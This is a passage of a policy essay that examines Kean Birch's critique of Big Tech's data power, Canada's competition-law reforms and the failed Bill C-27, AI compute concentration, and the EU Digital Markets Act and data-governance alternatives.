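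Birch also considers the "little lies" that ordinary users can tell, such as inventing details on Facebook, searching Google for random things or writing fake emails. He wonders how millions of such lies a day affect automated markets. At the ADM+S seminar he suggested that collecting more data makes people change their behavior more, until it becomes hard to tell whether the data is useful. Companies try to get around this by hiding how their systems work. He mentioned Google's secret algorithms and Amazon's opaque rules, which have produced a small industry of experts who advise businesses on them.

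Users' small lies are probably a weak check, partly because companies can infer a person's tastes from the people around her even if she shares very little, as Birch notes in his 2023 essay. If a woman tells Facebook that she loves golf, but her friends all discuss science fiction and she buys a new science fiction novel every week, she has probably not fooled anyone who can see the rest of the data.

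Birch's research with D. T. Cochrane and Callum Ward, *Data as asset?* (2021), gives another reason for doubt. They studied ten years of Big Tech's earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors, and found that the executives talked about users and engagement but hardly ever about personal data. Bilal explains that Birch uses the word "techcraft" for the methods that make people measurable and profitable in this way. If investors mostly want to know how many people use a service and how much, then someone who enters random searches into Google slightly improves the company's figures.

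False data matters more to advertisers, who pay for particular kinds of people to see their ads, and they are also the first to lose money from it. When a bot clicks on the bookseller's ad and nobody catches it, she pays for the click, and both the website and the exchange may earn from it. Birch mentions a lawsuit accusing Facebook of overstating viewing times by 60 to 80 percent. If the accusation is true, a platform can gain from bad data for as long as its customers believe it. The platform loses revenue when they find out and advertise elsewhere, which is harder for them to do if it has a monopoly.

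Lying also harms other users. A fake review misleads buyers as well as the platform, and false ratings from passengers make it harder for others to find a careful driver. Birch argues that people no longer have the reliable information that markets need, and these lies make that problem worse.

Users have had more success when they withhold something together. The Uber drivers who switched off their apps at airports raised the fare because the company needed their cars at that moment, and the drivers could see on their phones whether the plan was working. Some of Birch's other suggestions also involve no lying, such as paying in cash and voting for people who will protect privacy. Cash leaves no card record for a company to correct or fill in by inference, and a privacy law would cover people who don't have the time to invent a false life online.

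## Competition law, data and the control of AI

Besides a privacy law, Birch wants Canada to rewrite its competition law, though he at first doubted that such law could do much. In a 2020 newspaper column, *This is how Canada should deal with Big Tech*, he argued that traditional antitrust lawsuits were unlikely to help against companies that use data to learn what each customer will pay. He wanted a clear accounting of the data these companies hold, and rules limiting its collection to a single stated purpose and a limited time.

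### A law from another economy

Canada's Competition Act dates from the mid-1980s. In *Big Tech poses challenges our outdated competition laws were not designed to address*, Birch (2021) complained that Canada was standing still while other governments acted. The European Union was preparing its Digital Markets Act, Britain had set up a Digital Markets Unit, and the United States had put Lina Khan, a prominent critic of Amazon, in charge of the FTC. Canada's Competition Bureau, which enforces the act, had created a digital branch, but its work covered the whole economy.

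Birch's opponents compared Big Tech's data collection to store loyalty cards. He replied that the scale is completely different, since a supermarket learns only what its own shoppers buy. A new competitor to Google has few users, so it collects too little data to catch up, and investors won't fund it. Economists call the area around a company like Google a "kill zone". In a February 2022 article for *Policy Options*, a magazine of the Canadian think tank IRPP, Birch added that start-ups now find it safer to aim for a buyout by Big Tech than to compete with it.

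He also objected that defenders of the existing law looked only at short-term prices. Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether customers would leave if a company raised its price by, say, 5 percent. A search engine charges its users nothing, so a 5 percent increase would leave the price at zero. 'Damola Adediji, a doctoral candidate at the University of Ottawa who works with Birch, makes the same point about "free" services in *Identifying the implications of Big Tech and digital personal data for competition policy*.

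In 2023 Birch and Adediji published a report on how other countries had investigated and reformed competition in digital markets, and submitted it to Canada's competition policy review, according to York University's *Report tackles big tech, personal data collection ahead of Canada's competition policy review* (2023). Adediji says their later paper on government reports on the subject found officials in many countries worried that Big Tech uses data to enter neighboring markets and builds closed ecosystems with its own rules. The research shows that many officials share Birch's concerns, but not that the concerns are correct, since governments read each other's reports and may repeat each other's mistakes.

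Birch wants regulators to handle privacy and competition together because the two can conflict. At the ADM+S seminar he cited a journalist's observation that Facebook was facing a lawsuit for reducing privacy and Google for increasing it. A company that stops sharing data protects its users' privacy but also deprives its competitors of that data. CIGI's *Rethinking Canada's Competition Policy in a Digital Economy* (2023), the record of a workshop on Birch and Adediji's report, gives another example. New York City was moving to make food delivery apps share data with restaurants, and the apps objected on privacy grounds. The objection may have been self-serving, but someone who orders one pizza may not want the restaurant to keep her address. A regulator responsible for only privacy or only competition could easily overlook either the restaurant or the customer.

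### What Canada changed

In February 2022 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, promised to look at modernizing the act, and Parliament then passed three bills, as Fasken's *Bill C-59 receives royal assent* (2024) recounts. The first, in June 2022, added network effects to the factors for deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position, according to Lenczner Slaght (2025). It also let private parties bring abuse cases to the Competition Tribunal. The second, in December 2023, gave the Bureau powers to gather information for market studies and repealed the efficiencies defence, as Mondaq's *A new playing field* explains. That defence had allowed companies to complete a merger that harmed competition if the merger saved enough money.

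Until the third bill, in 2024, the Bureau had to show that a merger would harm competition. Now, if a merger significantly increases concentration or market share, the law presumes that it will do harm, and the companies have to show otherwise. Baker McKenzie's *Canada* (2024) calls the bill's amendments the most significant since 1986.

These changes meet several of Birch's complaints. A tribunal that considers network effects no longer looks only at prices, and the Bureau can study a digital market before it has a case to bring. The merger presumption does less about the kill zone, because a start-up with valuable data and hardly any sales adds very little to a buyer's market share, so the presumption may never apply. Participants in the CIGI workshop proposed that companies report the value of their data when they notify the Bureau of a merger, which would bring more of these purchases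 to its attention.

The three bills substantially rewrote Canada's competition law, but they didn't create a Canadian version of the Digital Markets Act, and they left privacy to separate legislation. Bill C-27, which the government introduced in 2022, combined a new privacy law with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Birch had criticized an earlier version of the privacy law because it was meant both to protect people's data and to help companies exploit it. C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, which left unsettled how companies may use personal data or build AI. The privacy law that remained in force dates from 2000, and Birch had called it "largely toothless and out-of-date".

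### Who controls AI?

Birch devotes only a few sentences to AI in each of these pieces, and what he says follows from his argument about data. AI developers need large datasets and substantial computing power, and Big Tech has both. Birch draws on Meredith Whittaker, then research director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, who argues that outside researchers depend on these companies for data and computing, so their research ends up following the companies' aims. He concludes that the public loses its say over which AI systems companies build and its ability to hold them to account for what their opaque algorithms do.

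Suppose a university team wants to build a system that finds illegal clauses in apartment leases. It rents computing power from a cloud company, which can't forbid the project but sets the price. If the company gives free computing power to teams that work on advertising, some researchers will switch to advertising, even though nobody has asked tenants which system they would prefer.

The argument is weak because it uses the word "data" for different things. Records of what people search for and buy are very useful for selling them things, but a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns mainly from text. The Competition Bureau's *Artificial intelligence and competition* (2024) notes that developers commonly take this text from public sources, and that recent models have learned from up to trillions of tokens, or pieces of text. A new company can therefore get most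 of the data it needs without access to people's shopping histories.

Computing power is much harder to get. The Bureau reports that a few large technology companies dominate both cloud computing and the supply of AI chips, and that building a data center is very expensive. A start-up would probably have to rent computing power from a company that also competes with it. Chips were also in short supply at the time.

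OpenAI and Anthropic fit this picture better than they fit Birch's. Both reached the frontier of AI without starting from a search engine, a social network or an app store, and investors gave them billions of dollars. This is a serious problem for his claim that Big Tech's data gives it an "insurmountable" position. But much of the money and computing came from Big Tech. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Birch was right that newcomers would depend on the large companies, but he overestimated the role of personal data in that dependence.

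Data may matter more in the future. The Competition Bureau cites research suggesting that developers could run out of public text within a few years, which would make private collections more valuable. It also describes how an AI system can improve by collecting data from its users, which can then attract more users. A chatbot company that began with public text could therefore end up with its own data enclave.

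More competition wouldn't necessarily give the public the say that Birch wants. If ten companies made leading models instead of a handful, customers would have more choice, but an applicant whom a bank turns down for a loan doesn't choose the bank's software. In *Personal Data Governance in the Big Tech Era*, Birch (2023) cites the law professor Frank Pasquale's view that society should decide which digital technologies it wants before anyone develops them. That would be a task for AI regulation, and C-27 was Canada's main attempt at it.

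### The case for waiting

The Competition Bureau asked for comments on its AI paper and received 28 submissions (Competition Bureau, 2025). In *Comments to the Competition Bureau Canada on Artificial Intelligence and Competition in Canada*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) argued against intervening. She described Canada's AI sector as vibrant and diverse, and saw no clear evidence of market failure, substantial barriers to entry or attempts to exclude rivals.

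The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, also called the sector thriving and pointed to start-ups in finance, clean technology and the life sciences. But it conceded that worries about the cost of entry were "understandable" for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build products, because these models need so much computing power.

The two submissions can be reconciled. A start-up that adapts an existing model to read medical scans needs fairly little computing power, and Canada can have hundreds of such companies, but very few companies anywhere can build the underlying model. Birch could reply to Omaar that Amazon also has many sellers, and that their number doesn't limit Amazon's power over them. If a model's owner raises its fees or cuts off access, the scan-reading company has the same problem as a suspended seller.

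That reply shows how harm could happen but gives no evidence that it has. The case for waiting is that a competition authority can act once a model's owner mistreats a customer, and will then have facts to work with. Rules written in 2021 to match Birch's commentary would probably have focused on personal data and paid too little attention to chips. But waiting can also delay a remedy. Google had run its advertising exchange for well over a decade before a court ordered it to change in 2026. As a middle course, some respondents told the Bureau to monitor large incumbents' investments in AI, according to Lexpert's *Artificial intelligence could spark anti-competitive conduct, Competition Bureau report finds*. Monitoring is cheap, and the Bureau could use it to learn whether a cloud company's investment in a start-up also restricts where the start-up can buy computing power.

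### Europe's advance rules

In an ordinary antitrust case, an authority has to prove abuse before it can intervene. The main alternative is the Digital Markets Act, which names certain companies as gatekeepers and tells them in advance what they may not do. For example, a gatekeeper can't combine personal data from its platform with data from its other services unless the user agrees. Birch lists the act among the more concerted efforts to rein in Big Tech, and in 2020 he was already urging Canada to learn from Europe.

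Gatekeepers have had to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act since March 2024. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay or let it combine their data for advertising. Meta's fine came to about 0.2 percent of its 2022 revenue of $116 billion. At the 2021 ADM+S seminar, Cohen said that European competition cases brought large fines that seemed to dissolve into endless negotiation. The Commission has shown that it will enforce the act, but the fines are a poor measure of whether the act works. A better measure would be how many developers now sell outside Apple's store and whether their customers pay less.

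The act is also hard to judge without agreement on its purpose. Andriychuk (2023), in *EU Digital Competition Law*, treats it as a new kind of tool in a field whose goals are still in dispute. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) asks whether such rules are meant to serve fairness, consumer welfare or equality, and notes that these can conflict. If a search engine has to show competing hotel-booking sites above its own, for example, those sites get a fairer chance, but a traveler who liked the old layout has to scroll further.

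The act covers cloud computing as well as app stores and search engines, so the Commission could apply it to computing power, the input that matters most to AI developers. But a rule against combining personal data wouldn't help a start-up that can't get enough chips.

### Thinking beyond the market

Birch's support for such rules is hard to reconcile with his thesis about markets. On January 27, 2023, the *National Post* published his column headlined "Canada has an opportunity to become more competitive and innovative". A week later he published the essay in which he says there are no markets anymore and tells regulators to "think beyond the market". Bilal draws the natural conclusion from the essay's position, that antitrust law is ill-suited to Big Tech because it assumes competition. If so, it is hard to see what Canada would gain by improving its Competition Act.

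The Digital Markets Act can be read as market design. European officials wanted markets that newcomers could enter, so they wrote rules that Apple and Google must follow. Birch describes school vouchers and spectrum auctions in much the same way. On this reading, governments and platforms both design markets, and the important differences are whom the design serves and who can change it. European voters have some indirect influence over the act, while a candle maker selling on an online marketplace has none over the marketplace's terms.

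"Beyond the market" would then mean giving up the idea that competition returns by itself once a court stops the misconduct. This is sensible, and the Google remedy, with its monitor and technical committee, supports it. It is less radical than Birch's slogan, because regulators would still be trying to make markets work. Like other market designers, they would have to guess how Apple will respond.

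### Who should govern data?

Birch's other proposals come closer to abandoning the market. He rejects the most market-friendly option, giving people property rights in their data so that companies have to pay for it. It is hard to say who owns a message between two friends or a photograph of them both. One person's data is also worth little. By Birch's figures, Facebook's owner had about 2.9 billion monthly users in 2022, so its revenue came to roughly $40 per user for the year. And if someone refused to sell her data, her friends' data would still reveal information about her.

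A data trust would hold many people's data and decide who may use it. Birch worries that Big Tech could pay the trust and carry on as before. He prefers a version he takes from the political scientist Barbara Prainsack, in which every use must have a direct and identifiable benefit to society. A trust could then allow a study of asthma and refuse to help a company profile poor neighborhoods. Someone would have to rule on harder cases, such as a drug company that wants the asthma data for an expensive new inhaler. There is little experience to draw on, since 80 percent of the projects in an early survey, GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit*, were less than five years old or not yet running.

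Data cooperatives would give control to their members, though Birch expects them to take a lot of work. The Institute for Family Studies' *Toward Associational Data Rights* (2026) proposes a similar idea, associations that bargain with technology companies on their members' behalf. Companies would have to negotiate in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would step in if talks failed. Bargaining collectively deals with the weakness of the single user better than Birch's suggestion of contracts with removable clauses, because a company can ignore one person who strikes out a clause more easily than it can ignore a million members. Cohen also warned at the seminar that ticking yes or no boxes doesn't necessarily protect anyone's privacy, since the company designs the screen where people choose.

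Birch gives Denmark as his example of data governance that already works. One personal number connects people there to welfare services and private companies, so someone who moves house updates her address only once. The system limits what others may use her data for and records who has looked at it. Denmark took decades to build this system, and its welfare state, which needed the data anyway, built much of it.

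He also suggested making investors responsible for the algorithms of the companies they own, much as banks have to test whether they could survive a crisis. Cohen's remarks later in the discussion suggest that this would be difficult, because companies tell investors too little about their data and algorithms for them to make informed decisions. Companies would therefore first have to account for their data holdings, as Birch demanded in 2020. The proposal would work oddly in AI, where some of the largest investors are Big Tech companies. Microsoft, for example, would have had to answer for OpenAI's systems while also selling it computing power.

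None of these data proposals would give the university team the computing power it needs. Participants in the CIGI workshop suggested a public data utility that would open government data to new companies, and the same reasoning supports public computing. The Bureau's paper mentions publicly available supercomputers as one way for developers to avoid building a data center or renting from a cloud company. A public agency that ran a supercomputer could give the lease project time on it because tenants need the project, though the agency would have to turn other projects away and explain why.
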